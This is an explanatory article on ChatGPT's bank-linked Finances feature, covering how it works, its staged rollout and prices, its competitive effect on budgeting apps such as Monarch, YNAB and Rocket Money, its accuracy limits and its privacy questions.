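# How ChatGPT's bank-linked finance feature affected budgeting apps and fintech companies

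## What did OpenAI launch, and who can use it?

Finances is a feature of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. It lets people in the United States link their bank, card, loan and investment accounts, shows their finances on a dashboard and answers questions using the linked data. OpenAI released it on May 15, 2026 as a preview for subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive consumer plan. In October, it began opening the feature to free users.

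Budgeting apps such as Monarch, YNAB and Rocket Money already did much of this. They are standalone products for tracking spending, budgets and net worth. They usually get their data from a data aggregator, a company such as Plaid, MX or Finicity that fetches a customer's account data from banks, with permission, and passes it to the app. Tracking requires only read-only access, which lets the app see balances and transactions but not move money or change an account. Finances works the same way, with ChatGPT in place of the budgeting app and Plaid as the aggregator.

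More than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about budgets, investments and financial plans, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). The figure is OpenAI's own and counts people who ask about money, not people who have linked an account. OpenAI gives no separate figure for the United States, the only country where Finances is available.

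### From linking an account to asking a question

To connect accounts, a user opens Finances from the ChatGPT sidebar and selects "Get started", or types "@Finances, connect my accounts" in any conversation. ChatGPT then sends the user to Plaid to sign in and choose which institutions to link, after which the user returns to ChatGPT. Some banks require a further step, such as entering a security code or accepting new terms. Plaid connects to more than 12,000 financial institutions, according to OpenAI's help page *Finances in ChatGPT*, so OpenAI does not need to build its own connection to each one.

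ChatGPT then syncs the account data, and each transaction is categorized (as groceries, rent or salary, for example) so that the software can add up spending by type. This usually takes a few minutes, but in rare cases it takes several hours. Later syncs run automatically, and the Finances page shows the time of the last one.

The user then sees the dashboard. Its panels cover:

- spending by category, and this month's spending against recent trends
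- upcoming payments, household bills, and subscriptions with their next charge dates
- net worth over time
- the division of a portfolio among stocks, bonds, funds, cash and crypto, and daily changes in stock holdings.

Users can reorder the panels or choose which ones appear. A panel shows up only when ChatGPT has enough data to fill it, so someone who links only a checking account will probably see fewer panels than someone who also links a brokerage account.

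Users can ask questions on the Finances page or in an ordinary chat. OpenAI's suggested questions include which subscriptions the user is paying for, whether any payments are duplicates, and how to pay down credit card debt. ChatGPT may cite the data behind an answer so that the user can check it. At launch, these conversations ran by default on GPT-5.5 Thinking, which scored 79 out of 100 on OpenAI's own personal finance benchmark.

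Users can tell ChatGPT about things that affect their budget but do not appear in bank records, such as a partner paying half the rent, a debt to a parent, or a plan to buy a car early next year. ChatGPT can save these as "financial memories" and use them in later conversations about money. Users can also record a property or private loan that Plaid cannot access, but these entries stay current only if the user updates them, since no bank supplies the figures. Users can view and delete financial memories from the Finances page.

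### What ChatGPT can see and what it cannot do

Through Plaid, ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments, and loans and other debts. It cannot see full account numbers. Within Finances, it cannot move money, pay bills, make trades, change account settings or retirement contributions, open or close accounts, or file taxes. OpenAI states that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary (an adviser with a legal duty to act in the client's interest), a registered investment adviser or a tax preparer, and that users are responsible for their own decisions.

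A user can also link a credit report from Experian, one of the three big US credit bureaus, with or without linking a bank account. Experian checks the user's identity in its own form, then shares the report and a credit score with ChatGPT and updates both monthly. Checking the score this way does not lower it. ChatGPT can explain which factors affect the score, but it cannot dispute an error or freeze the user's credit.

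The data ChatGPT can read also depends on what each bank agrees to share. A bank may supply balances but no full transaction history, or a loan without its interest rate or due date. ChatGPT can also miscategorize transactions. For example, a user might buy $80 of groceries with a credit card and later pay the card bill from a checking account. If ChatGPT counts both transactions as spending, it will report $160 instead of $80. OpenAI warns of this problem with card payments, and of similar ones with transfers, reimbursements and duplicate pending transactions. The user can ask ChatGPT which transactions it included, reclassify the wrong ones and have it remember the correction.

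The ban on taking action applies to Finances, not to all of ChatGPT. Since August 25, Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to let ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, sign in to some websites and complete tasks there, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). OpenAI's examples include choosing and signing up for a utility plan, and the agent must ask for confirmation before making a payment. ChatGPT Work has different permissions from Finances, and OpenAI does not present it as part of that feature.

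### One savings question, two answers

OpenAI published two ChatGPT answers to a request for a plan to save a little more over the next few months, one with linked accounts and one without, to show what linking adds. The answer without linked accounts gives sensible but generic advice. It suggests setting a concrete target, looking first at food delivery, subscriptions and impulse purchases, automating a transfer every payday, and checking one number a week. It also includes an estimate that a light version of this plan could free up a few hundred dollars a month.

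With linked accounts, ChatGPT starts from the user's own spending between February 1 and May 9 and takes into account a $110,000 salary. It proposes a limit for each of four spending categories and suggests canceling one or two subscriptions. It lists monthly savings of $200 on dining, $200 on shopping, $150 on transportation, $125 on groceries and $30 on subscriptions, for a total of $705. Each amount is at or near the middle of a range given earlier in the answer, and those ranges add up to $520 to $900. ChatGPT then suggests automatically moving $500 a month into savings and treating the rest as a stretch goal.

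The addition is correct, but the savings do not follow from the spending figures in the same answer. The user spent $1,620 on dining from February 1 to May 9, which is 98 days, or about 3.2 months. That is about $503 a month, so a $450 cap would save about $53 a month, not the $200 in ChatGPT's answer. The table repeats this calculation for the other categories, but keeps the $30 given for subscriptions because that category has no cap to test.

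| Category | Spending, Feb 1–May 9 | Monthly average | Proposed limit | Saving in OpenAI's example | Saving the limit would produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining | $1,620 | $503 | $450 a month | $200 | $53 |
| Shopping | $1,250 | $388 | $300 a month | $200 | $88 |
| Transportation | $1,450 | $450 | $400 a month | $150 | $50 |
| Groceries and household | $2,150 | $667 | $125–150 a week | $125 | $16–124 |
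| Subscriptions and bills | $420 | $130 | Cancel one or two | $30 | $30 |
| Total | $6,890 | $2,138 | | $705 | $237–345 |

On these numbers, the plan would free between a third and a half of the $705. ChatGPT says it relied mostly on February to April, but even if the user had spent the entire amount in those three months and nothing in May, the limits would save only about $385 to $494 a month. That is less than the $500 ChatGPT proposes to move automatically, so a user who set up the transfer would have to find the difference elsewhere. Cutting $705 would also mean cutting a third of everything the user spends in these categories, which is a lot for someone who asked to save "a little bit more".

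One example doesn't show how often such errors occur, but OpenAI chose this one for its announcement. The answer that uses linked accounts is more useful in one respect, because it identifies the user's largest spending categories and sets a limit for each. Its dollar figures look just as tailored to the user, but they are too high, and a reader has to redo the arithmetic to find that out.

### Rollout dates and prices

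OpenAI extended Finances in stages, according to its release notes. Pro subscribers got it on May 15, on the web and on iPhones. Plus subscribers got it on June 26 (June 25 according to an update to the launch announcement), when it also became available on Android phones for both plans. On September 21, OpenAI added Experian credit reports and scores, at first for Plus and Pro. The rollout to Free and Go users began on October 2. Some of these steps were gradual, so not every eligible user had access on the first day.

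Finances comes with the ChatGPT plan, so its cost depends on which plan a person has. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* gives US prices of $8 a month for Go and $20 for Plus. Some accounts of the launch list Pro at $100 a month and others at $200. Both are correct, because Pro has more than one tier. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists three, at $100, $200 and $500 a month, which differ mainly in how much use they include. OpenAI introduced the $500 tier only on September 29, when it also reopened the $200 tier to new subscribers.

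| Plan | US price per month | Access to Finances from |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | May 15, 2026 |
| Plus | $20 | Late June 2026 |
| Go | $8 | October 2, 2026 |
| Free | $0 | October 2, 2026 |

These dates limit how much effect we can expect to see in budgeting apps' figures. For the first six weeks, only people who paid at least $100 a month for ChatGPT could use Finances. In late June, the minimum fell to $20 a month. Free access, which is most likely to draw people away from paid apps, had existed for only about two months by early December.

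### The promised Intuit link

At launch, OpenAI said that support for Intuit was "coming soon" as another way to connect accounts. Intuit makes the tax software TurboTax and owns Credit Karma, a free service that recommends loans and credit cards. OpenAI said users might later be able to check their odds of approval for a recommended credit card and apply for it inside ChatGPT. They might also be able to get an estimate of the tax on a stock sale and book a session with a tax expert there.

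There is no sign that the Intuit connection has shipped. The November version of OpenAI's help page lists two connections, Plaid for financial accounts and Experian for credit reports. The release notes up to October 30 don't include an Intuit connection in Finances either.

Intuit has its own apps inside ChatGPT, but they are separate from the missing link between Intuit and Finances. Intuit (2026) announced them on February 5, three months before Finances, for Free, Plus and Pro users in the United States. The TurboTax app estimates a refund and lets the user book a tax expert, and the Credit Karma app explains the user's credit profile and offers cards and loans to match it. Some of what OpenAI described in May was therefore already possible. But users must log in to an Intuit account to get personal answers, and the apps rely on Intuit's data about them, which stays within Intuit's apps.

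## Which companies stood to lose, and by what mechanism?

What a company could lose to Finances depends on how it earns money. Monarch, YNAB and Copilot Money sell subscriptions, so they lose when a customer cancels or never signs up. Credit Karma and NerdWallet are free to use and earn a fee when someone takes a loan or credit card they recommend, so they lose when people get that recommendation elsewhere. Rocket Money and Empower use a free or cheap money tool to find customers for mortgages or wealth management. Some startups have built an AI chat on top of Plaid data, a product very similar to Finances.

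### Subscription apps

Monarch charges $99.99 a year or $14.99 a month for its standard plan, and $199 a year for one with more advanced planning, according to *Monarch Money*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Copilot Money's *Honest and thoughtful pricing* lists its app at $95 a year, and YNAB charges $109 a year. Monarch and YNAB take no advertising or referral income, so subscriptions have to cover all their costs.

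Those costs rise with every active user, which is unusual for software. Plaid bills an app each month for every bank login a customer has linked, with separate fees for transactions, debts and investments. It charges for the full month even if the customer linked the account on the last day, and it keeps charging when the connection is broken or the app fetches nothing. Monarch also pays other suppliers for credit scores, home values and car values.

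Plaid shows its rates only to companies that apply for access, and large customers pay less than small ones. If, for example, an app paid 30 cents a month for each linked login, a household with eight logins would cost it $28.80 a year, or 29% of Monarch's standard price. Monarch has offered new customers up to half off their first year, and at half price the share would be 58%. An app with data costs this high has little room to cut its price in response to a free competitor. In *Why there's no cheaper alternative to Plaid for US bank data*, willisallstead, the founder of a small budgeting app, says the app has no true free tier because of Plaid's cost.

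### Referral businesses

Credit Karma attracts people with a free credit score, then shows them cards and loans that suit their credit profile. Linked bank accounts help Credit Karma because they show which cards a person already has. Val Agostino, Monarch's chief executive, called it a "credit ad platform" with $1.6 billion in yearly revenue. The remark comes from a panel of founders and chief executives that Asplund published in *Why failed* after Intuit announced it would close Mint, its free budgeting app.

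Finances now offers a free credit score too. Someone who checks it in ChatGPT and then asks which card to get may never see Credit Karma's offers, in which case Credit Karma would earn nothing from that person's next card. But Intuit may also gain if its promised link with Finances lets users apply for cards inside ChatGPT. Credit Karma could then lose visits and still collect fees, and whether Intuit gained or lost overall would depend on how it and OpenAI split the money.

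NerdWallet earns its fees mostly from people who come to read about financial products, and it has been adding net worth tracking. Its readers can already ask ChatGPT to compare credit cards without linking a bank account. Any traffic it loses that way is due to chatbots in general rather than the bank-linked feature, and the loss would have begun before May 2026.

### Funnel products

Rocket Money has more than 10 million members, and its owner, Rocket Companies, can offer them mortgages. Empower offers a free dashboard of accounts and investments, then directs wealthier users to its paid advisers. Sacra's *Budgeting Apps as Acquisition Funnels* argues that neither tool needs to make a profit, because the money comes from the mortgages and the advice.

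Such a company therefore loses almost nothing when a dashboard user leaves, unless that user would have hired an adviser. A 1% annual fee on a $500,000 portfolio, for example, is $5,000 a year, as much as 50 Monarch subscriptions. Most people who open a free dashboard will never hire an adviser, but if Finances draws away the few who would have, the loss would show up months or years later, in advisory fees rather than in the app's own figures.

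Rocket Money has some protection because it also does things for its members, such as canceling subscriptions and negotiating bills, which Finances cannot do.

### Startups that put an AI chat on Plaid data

A startup can rent bank connections from Plaid and a language model from OpenAI or one of its competitors. This makes an AI budgeting app quick to build, but the startup owns neither of the parts that make the app useful. OpenAI has its own model and now has the Plaid connection too. *ChatGPT's new personal finance feature* (Beliūnas, 2026) forecast an "existential" threat to these startups four days after the launch, when only Pro subscribers could use Finances.

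OpenAI had already closed one such app. It bought Hiro Finance, an AI personal finance startup, on April 14, 2026 and shut its consumer app six days later, according to the design agency Ergomania. The closure does not count as a failure caused by Finances, since OpenAI closed the app itself almost a month before the launch. The acquisition removed one competitor and brought engineers who had worked on categorization and cash flow forecasts to OpenAI.

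### The bundling argument

Sacra's *Bundled Ecosystems Threaten Budgeting Apps*, which predates Finances, argues that the greatest danger to Monarch comes from large companies that add budgeting to another product. Their tools may be worse, but they can still win if they are good enough and people already have them. Sacra was referring to Intuit, Rocket and Empower. ChatGPT also fits this description, though its main product is a general chatbot.

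One household's costs illustrate how the argument changed with each stage of the rollout. A couple pays $99.99 a year for Monarch, which gives each of them a login, and is deciding whether to replace it with Finances. OpenAI does not let subscribers share a ChatGPT login. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* rules out a cheaper annual plan, so the table multiplies the monthly price by 12. It also rounds Monarch's price to $100.

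| Cheapest plan with Finances | Price per year | One partner already has the plan | One partner buys the plan | Both partners buy the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, from May 15 | $1,200 | Saves $100 | Costs $1,100 more | Costs $2,300 more |
| Plus, from late June | $240 | Saves $100 | Costs $140 more | Costs $380 more |
| Free, from October 2 | $0 | Saves $100 | Saves $100 | Saves $100 |

A couple who already have the right ChatGPT plan save the same $100 at every stage. They would save $109 by replacing YNAB and $95 by replacing Copilot Money. The number of households in that position grew as the feature reached more plans. At first, only people already paying at least $1,200 a year for ChatGPT could save anything, and they are probably the people to whom $100 matters least. In the Plus stage, buying ChatGPT just to replace a budgeting app still made no financial sense. Since October,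 Finances has been the cheaper option for everyone in the United States, whether or not they pay for ChatGPT.

OpenAI also has an advantage in finding customers. On Asplund's panel, Ankur Nagpal, founder of the tax and investing startup Carry, said some consumer finance apps were paying $600 to $1,000 to win one paying customer. At $99.99 a year, an app would need six to ten years to earn that back, even before paying for data. Monarch and YNAB have mostly avoided this expense through word of mouth and, in YNAB's case, free budgeting lessons. OpenAI can offer Finances to people when they ask ChatGPT how to budget and might otherwise look for an app.

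Other chatbots can also offer bank-linked finance features. *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* (Chen, 2026) described one for Anthropic's Claude in November. From then on, a customer who left a budgeting app for a chatbot may have chosen one other than ChatGPT.

### The cost of leaving an app

The main reply to the bundling argument is that saving $100 a year may not be worth the trouble of leaving Monarch. A new Monarch customer has to link each institution, correct the categories, import old transactions and set goals. Many also write rules that Monarch applies automatically, such as splitting every Costco charge between groceries, household goods and children's things, or keeping Venmo reimbursements out of the budget. If a couple needed five hours to rebuild all this elsewhere, the first year's saving would come to $20 an hour.

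Transaction history is harder to rebuild, because some banks share only a limited period of it with a newly linked service. People who share a budgeting account also have to agree to leave. Monarch gives household members their own logins and lets them mark accounts as personal, partner's or shared, and up to six people can use one YNAB subscription. OpenAI describes no shared household account for Finances. Some Monarch users would save no money by canceling, because their financial adviser pays $14.99 a month per client for their access.

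Annual billing delays cancellations, because a customer who renewed in March 2026 has paid until March 2027 and saves nothing by leaving early. If renewals were spread evenly over the year, only about 18% of annual subscribers would have come up for renewal between the start of free access and early December.

The prospect of losing rules and history helps a budgeting app keep existing customers much more than it helps the app attract new ones. Someone who has never used a budgeting app has no rules or history to lose. A Monarch customer can also try Finances without leaving Monarch, then let the Monarch subscription lapse if Finances turns out to be enough. Because ChatGPT remembers corrections and financial details, Finances also becomes harder to leave the more someone uses it.

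### What happened to Mint

Mint shows how a free budgeting app can fail. It started in 2007, and Intuit bought it for $170 million about two and a half years later, hoping to turn its users into TurboTax customers. Mint had 25 million registered accounts when Intuit announced in November 2023 that it would close the app, which it did in early 2024.

Mint earned its money from referrals. According to the analyst Kaul, when an app that relies on referrals is under pressure to earn more, it shows more offers and favors those with the highest commissions, which makes it worse to use. Mint's revenue was still only $2 to $3 per user, according to Asplund, who doesn't say whether that was per month or per year.

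At the assumed 30 cents a month, one bank login costs $3.60 a year, which is more than Mint earned per user if the $2 to $3 figure is annual. If the figure is monthly, Mint earned $24 to $36 a year per user, enough to pay for six to ten logins but not much else. Agostino, Mint's first product manager, said the app was always losing money and blamed the cost of keeping bank connections working. But Agostino left Mint years before it closed, did not know its later losses, and runs a company that gained from the closure.

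Credit Karma also used the referral model, and by Agostino's figure it made $1.6 billion a year. Mint's failure therefore suggests only that referrals couldn't support Mint's free service, which had to keep paying for bank data while earning little from each user.

OpenAI may now have the same problem. If it pays Plaid on anything like the usual terms, each free user who links a bank adds a monthly cost and brings in no subscription revenue. Advertising could cover some of that cost, and OpenAI planned to test ads on the Free and Go plans, according to Subscription Insider's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Go Globally and Plans U.S. Ad Tests in ChatGPT*. OpenAI can also afford to lose money on Finances if the feature keeps people using ChatGPT, as Intuit did for years with Mint. But Intuit eventually closed Mint, and OpenAI could do the same with Finances because it is not the company's main business.

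Intuit directed Mint's users to Credit Karma, which took over some of Mint's features but, according to the panel, not its budgeting tools. Many of the keenest users went to paid apps instead. Monarch reported that its number of new users doubled immediately and that its subscriber base grew twentyfold over the next year. Copilot Money's pricing page carries reviews from that November by people who had just left Mint, including one who had used it for almost a decade. Copilot chose those reviews, so they don't indicate how many people switched.

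Most Mint users probably did not start paying for Monarch, which had just over 500,000 paying subscribers in March 2026. Even if all of them had come from Mint, they would equal only 2% of Mint's registered accounts. Many of those accounts must have been inactive, but 500,000 is still only 38% of the 1.3 million monthly users Kaul gave for Mint in an earlier count.

Mint's history gives some support to both arguments. Its users stayed for years while better apps were available, which fits the idea that people avoid the work of switching. When Mint's closure forced them to move, many did so within weeks, helped by Monarch's tool for importing their Mint history. This suggests people will do the work of setting up a new app, at least when they have a strong reason to leave the old one. Monarch's customers have a much weaker reason to switch to Finances, since Monarch still works. Many of them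 have also turned down free products before, including Credit Karma and Empower, so a free price alone may not tempt them.

### What each mechanism predicts

If Finances is taking business from these companies, different figures should fall for each type of company. Most of these figures can also fall for other reasons.

| Type of company | What should happen if Finances is taking its business | What else could cause it |
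|---|---|---|
| Subscription apps | More cancellations at renewal, fewer trials and new subscribers, bigger discounts | The end of growth from former Mint users, other budgeting apps, Claude's finance tool |
| Referral businesses | Fewer visits and less referral income per member, with some of Intuit's referrals arriving through ChatGPT | Lenders approving fewer people, changes in web search, chatbots used without linked accounts |
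| Funnel products | Fewer new dashboard users, then fewer mortgage or advisory customers from the dashboard | Mortgage rates, stock prices |
| AI startups | Closures, sales at low prices, failed funding rounds or a change of product | The high failure rate of startups in general |

If bundling matters more, subscription apps should see cancellations rise after each stage of the rollout, among long-standing customers as well as new ones. If the difficulty of leaving matters more, existing customers should mostly stay and new sign-ups should fall. Those who do cancel should mainly be people in their first year, who have written few rules, and people who use the app on their own. Total revenue is a weak test of either argument. Monarch's was still growing in September 2026, by Sacra's estimate, but an app can grow and still win fewer customers than it would have without Finances.

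The first quarter of 2027 should be more informative than anything in 2026. Kaul notes that budgeting apps usually see a surge of new users early in the year, when people make resolutions about money. Annual subscriptions bought then come up for renewal in the same months, as do those of many people who left Mint in the winter of 2023–24. These customers will be deciding for the first time whether to pay for another year while Finances is free.

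## Can ChatGPT do the job of a budgeting app?

Finances can replace a budgeting app for someone who mainly wants to know where their money went. It is a weaker substitute for someone who sets spending limits in advance, shares the app with a partner, or wants the app to cancel subscriptions. Because budgeting apps differ, the table names the apps each entry applies to.

| Task | Finances | Budgeting apps |
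|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions | Answers questions in the user's own words | Several now include an AI chat, among them Monarch and Quicken Simplifi |
| Categorization | Automatic, with corrections through chat | Automatic, with direct edits, plus user-written rules in Monarch |
| Budgets | Helps draw up a budget and checks progress when asked | Monarch, YNAB, Copilot Money and Rocket Money keep running limits |
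| Alerts | Credit report changes, plus a weekly report in one reviewer's trial | The same four apps show when spending passes a limit |
| Shared household use | No shared account | Monarch, YNAB and Origin let partners share |
| Investments | Net worth, allocation and daily changes in stock holdings | Varies widely, and Origin also runs retirement simulations |
| Canceling subscriptions | Lists them for the user to cancel | Rocket Money cancels them for the user |

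### Questions about past spending

Finances is most useful for questions that would otherwise take several searches. In the University of Maryland's *OpenAI Taps Smith's Daniel McCarthy* (2026), McCarthy, a marketing professor in OpenAI's early testing group, gives the example of asking for all airline travel over the past two years. In an ordinary budgeting app, the user might have to search for each airline by name. But ChatGPT can only go back two years if the bank shares that much history.

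Eric Hal Schwartz tested the feature in July for the TechRadar article *I tried ChatGPT's new finance feature*. When Schwartz asked about the year's spending on eating out, ChatGPT broke it down by restaurant and noted a recent rise. It also picked out several spikes, which Schwartz recognized as birthdays and family celebrations. When Schwartz asked what had changed that month, ChatGPT pointed to a few large purchases in new places. After Schwartz explained that these were gifts, it concluded that everyday spending had stayed fairly steady.

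After two months, Schwartz was saving about $67 a month, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT Plus costs me $20 a month*. Of this, $21.98 came from canceling two forgotten subscriptions, $10 from renewing a discount on internet service, and about $35 from ordering delivery less often. ChatGPT found the subscriptions and wrote talking points for the call to the internet company. A budgeting app that lists recurring charges could have found the same subscriptions, so the trial shows that Finances can be useful but not that it works better than an app.

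Schwartz reported no errors, but neither article describes checking ChatGPT's totals against bank statements. A missing or duplicated transaction is hard to spot in a well-written answer.

Rob Berger, a personal finance writer who has used Monarch for about a year, compared it with ChatGPT in *I Tested ChatGPT for Finance Against My Budgeting App*, a video and podcast episode. He asked ChatGPT to build a dashboard with a clickable pie chart of spending and to identify suspicious transactions and recurring expenses. With requests like this, users can get views of their data that no app developer has built.

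Berger's *Best AI-Powered Finance Apps*, updated in August, still recommends Monarch for most people. It argues that tools built to connect accounts and track money over time remain the best at doing so. The article names no specific mistakes by ChatGPT, and it describes Finances as limited to Pro subscribers, although Plus subscribers had gotten it two months earlier. It also includes a discount code for Monarch, so Berger may have a commercial interest in the recommendation.

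### Correcting mistakes

When software miscategorizes a transaction, the user needs an easy way to correct it, and the correction needs to last. A Monarch rule applies the same way to every matching charge, while Finances relies on ChatGPT to remember what the user told it. OpenAI gives no figure for how reliably ChatGPT applies a remembered correction. If ChatGPT sometimes forgot how to split a Costco charge, the user would have to check every Costco charge, work that a rule avoids.

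Bank data also lacks the detail needed to categorize some purchases. A $90 Amazon order of diapers and books appears in Finances as a single payment to Amazon. According to Berger, Monarch can read the order through a browser extension and categorize the items by their descriptions.

Origin, a finance app with its own AI adviser, has argued in several articles that ChatGPT is no substitute for a dedicated app. *Can ChatGPT Replace a Budgeting App?* claims that Origin keeps corrections and budget targets, while ChatGPT has to reconstruct spending patterns each time someone asks. That criticism is too strong when applied to Finances, which can save corrections and financial memories.

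Origin's point about arithmetic is better founded. An app adds up spending with ordinary code, while a language model can write a fluent answer that contains a wrong number. OpenAI's own savings example has this problem. ChatGPT can run code to do calculations, which should prevent addition errors, but the errors in that example were in the estimates being added.

### Keeping to a budget

OpenAI lists budget planning among the uses of Finances, and one of its sample questions is whether the user is on pace to stay within a grocery budget. But none of the nine dashboard panels that OpenAI describes shows a budget. A user could tell ChatGPT to remember a $600 monthly limit for groceries and ask about it later. If they had spent $350 by the 15th, ChatGPT could work out that they were on pace to spend about $700. Monarch shows progress against a limit whenever the user opens the budget, which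 probably matters most in months when the user would rather not ask.

YNAB is even harder to replace, because its users assign money to categories before spending it. Someone who sets aside $200 for restaurants and spends $240 has to take the extra $40 from another category, such as clothes. ChatGPT could talk a user through this once. To do YNAB's job, it would have to keep a balance for every category, update the balances with each transaction and make sure their total always matched the money in the bank. OpenAI doesn't say that Finances does this.

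Alerts are a smaller gap. OpenAI's help page describes them only for changes to a credit report, such as a new account or inquiry. Schwartz also got a weekly report, which flagged an $11.99 streaming add-on left over from a series Schwartz had finished. A week's delay hardly matters for a subscription, but someone who passes a dining limit on Friday could keep overspending all weekend without knowing.

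### Couples and subscriptions

Two people who share expenses need the same totals and categories. Origin includes a partner at no extra cost and lets the couple filter transactions by person. With Finances, each partner could link the joint account to their own ChatGPT account, but they would have to make corrections and save financial memories separately. If one partner recorded a $300 transfer as a reimbursement and the other didn't, their spending totals in ChatGPT could differ by $300.

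Rocket Money already canceled subscriptions for its members, and in August it began offering some of them an agent that cancels subscriptions when they ask by text message. Schwartz opened Finances through the ChatGPT Work agent but still canceled both subscriptions personally.

OpenAI has been letting its agents do more outside Finances. In November it added Wallet, which lets agents make purchases for the user (Bonk, *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*, 2026). Such an agent might also be able to cancel a subscription that Finances has found.

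### Investments and long-term plans

Finances tracks investments, but Origin argues that a serious planning tool should do more, such as estimate the chance that someone's savings will last through retirement. Origin's app does this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which simulates many ways the market could move and counts how often the savings last. Origin says ChatGPT cannot do this, which is doubtful because ChatGPT can write and run code. However, a user would have to ask for the simulation and check its assumptions.

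Linking accounts should improve ChatGPT's advice, because the user no longer has to type in every balance and debt. Independent researchers haven't tested this yet. They have given chatbots written prompts or profiles instead of linked accounts, and much of their work concerns investing rather than budgeting.

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) report the most favorable results in *AI Financial Advice*. They had survey respondents write their own prompts, collected GPT-5.2's advice and simulated what would happen if people followed it. They compared the results with what respondents said they already did and with the best choices in a life cycle model, an economic model of saving and investing from working age through retirement. Following the advice would move people closer to the model's choices, with larger savings buffers, wider use of diversified stock funds and fewer stocks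 as they aged.

The advice was weaker when circumstances changed. The chatbot adjusted poorly to shocks such as unemployment and let portfolios drift instead of rebalancing them, according to MIT Sloan. More structured prompts improved the advice. Linked accounts might also help by supplying facts that people leave out. A missing paycheck would show up in the data, for example, but the model would still have to detect it and change the plan.

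Other research suggests that models can make little use of relevant facts they have been given. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that the models' investment recommendations depended mainly on a client's stated risk tolerance, while age, income, investment horizon and the need for ready cash had little influence. If Finances has the same weakness, a user who links every account could get much the same portfolio advice as before.

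Relying on stated risk tolerance is a problem because people often answer the same risk question differently on different days. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 800 real household profiles, changing only the risk answer. Most models changed their advice about as much as they did when told that the answer was very reliable. The swings in advice were 2.4 to 3.3 times as large as the answer's actual reliability justified.

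Warning the models that the answer was unreliable made some of them steadier, but they then recommended that clients unwilling to take any risk put 22% of their money in stocks, up from 4%. On a $50,000 portfolio, that is $11,000 instead of $2,000.

Advice can also depend on who is asking. Choukhmane and colleagues found that men and women received different advice on how much of their money to invest in stocks. Two-thirds of the gap came from differences in the prompts they wrote, and one-third from gender labels attached to otherwise identical prompts. The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes a study in which advice varied by chatbot and by the gender and race of the person in the scenario, though the advice was not necessarily wrong.

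These weaknesses are a reason not to rely on ChatGPT for large investment decisions, but they aren't much of a reason to keep a budgeting app, because many apps don't offer investment advice. Quicken, for example, says the AI assistant in Simplifi does not give tax, investment or legal advice.

### What the benchmark scores measure

OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals to build its personal finance benchmark and grade ChatGPT's answers to difficult tasks. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5 out of 100, GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 79, and the older GPT-5.3 Instant scored 59.4, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now wants access to your bank account*.

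A score of 79 is a weighted combination of the experts' ratings of answer quality and the answers' accuracy, so it does not mean that 79% of the answers were right. OpenAI does not give the weights or the separate scores. If the two counted equally, a model could reach 79 with 95 for quality and 63 for accuracy, or the other way around. The difference would matter a lot to someone deciding whether to trust a spending total.

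The announcement also gives no score for a budgeting app or a human planner, so the benchmark cannot show whether ChatGPT does better than either. The announcement does not report how often Finances miscategorizes a transaction or misses a bill, the errors a budgeting app's customers would notice first.

The scores may not apply to the version people use now. GPT-5.5 Thinking was the default at launch, but OpenAI's current help page doesn't name a model or say whether free users get the same one as subscribers. This could matter a great deal, since the scores of GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking differed by almost 20 points, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored only 3.5 points higher than Thinking.

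Origin advertises a higher score from a different test. Origin's *ChatGPT Just Launched Personal Finance Features, But…They're Already Late* reports that the company's AI adviser scored 98.3% on a sample exam for certified financial planners, in a test with 6,000 questions that took 432 hours. Origin puts the average human planner at 79.5%. It also gives a range of 95% to 97% across repeated runs, which does not include the 98.3% score.

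Origin compares its 98.3% with ChatGPT's 82.5 and attributes the difference to better design, but the scores come from different tests and don't support that claim. By Origin's own figures, GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, scored 93.8% on the exam, 4.5 points below Origin's adviser. Origin fairly criticizes OpenAI for designing, running and reporting its own benchmark, but Origin is also reporting a result for a product it sells. The exam questions also supply the facts needed to answer them, while a linked account may have missing transactions and wrong categories.

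### Privacy

Finances and many budgeting apps get the same kind of bank data through Plaid, so their privacy differences come from what each company does with that data and what else it knows about the user.

A single ChatGPT setting controls whether OpenAI can train its models on a user's conversations, including those about linked accounts. According to Berger, Quicken promises not to train the underlying models on conversations with its assistant, though it may review those conversations internally for quality. Other budgeting apps have their own terms.

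When a user disconnects a bank account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days. Plaid deletes the data associated with the ChatGPT connection in the same period, but it may keep some information where the law permits or requires it. Past conversations, including any financial details in them, such as $1,620 spent on dining, stay in the chat history until the user deletes them. Users have to delete financial memories separately. Temporary chats stay out of the history, but they cannot use linked accounts.

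Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, considers OpenAI's safeguards insufficient for bank data, Cyber Daily reported. Shetty also told The Record that a chatbot lacks a professional adviser's obligations to protect clients' privacy and act in their best interests. This second objection matters most to people who would use ChatGPT instead of a human adviser, since budgeting apps do not usually have those duties either.

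Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at the AI security company Noma Security, told The Record that read-only access is meaningfully safer than an agent that can move money. But someone who took over a ChatGPT account could still see the owner's balances, debts, investments and goals in one place. A thief who got into a Monarch account would see much of the same information, but the ChatGPT account may also hold years of conversations about health, work and relationships.

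In NYU's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Connect to Your Bank Accounts*, Rosanna Bellini, an assistant professor at the university, warned that linking joint or custodial accounts can reveal a spouse's or child's finances without their consent. Linking them to a budgeting app can do the same. Bellini was also concerned that ChatGPT can build revealing profiles from personal data. That concern applies more strongly to ChatGPT than to a budgeting app, because people also use ChatGPT for many other things.

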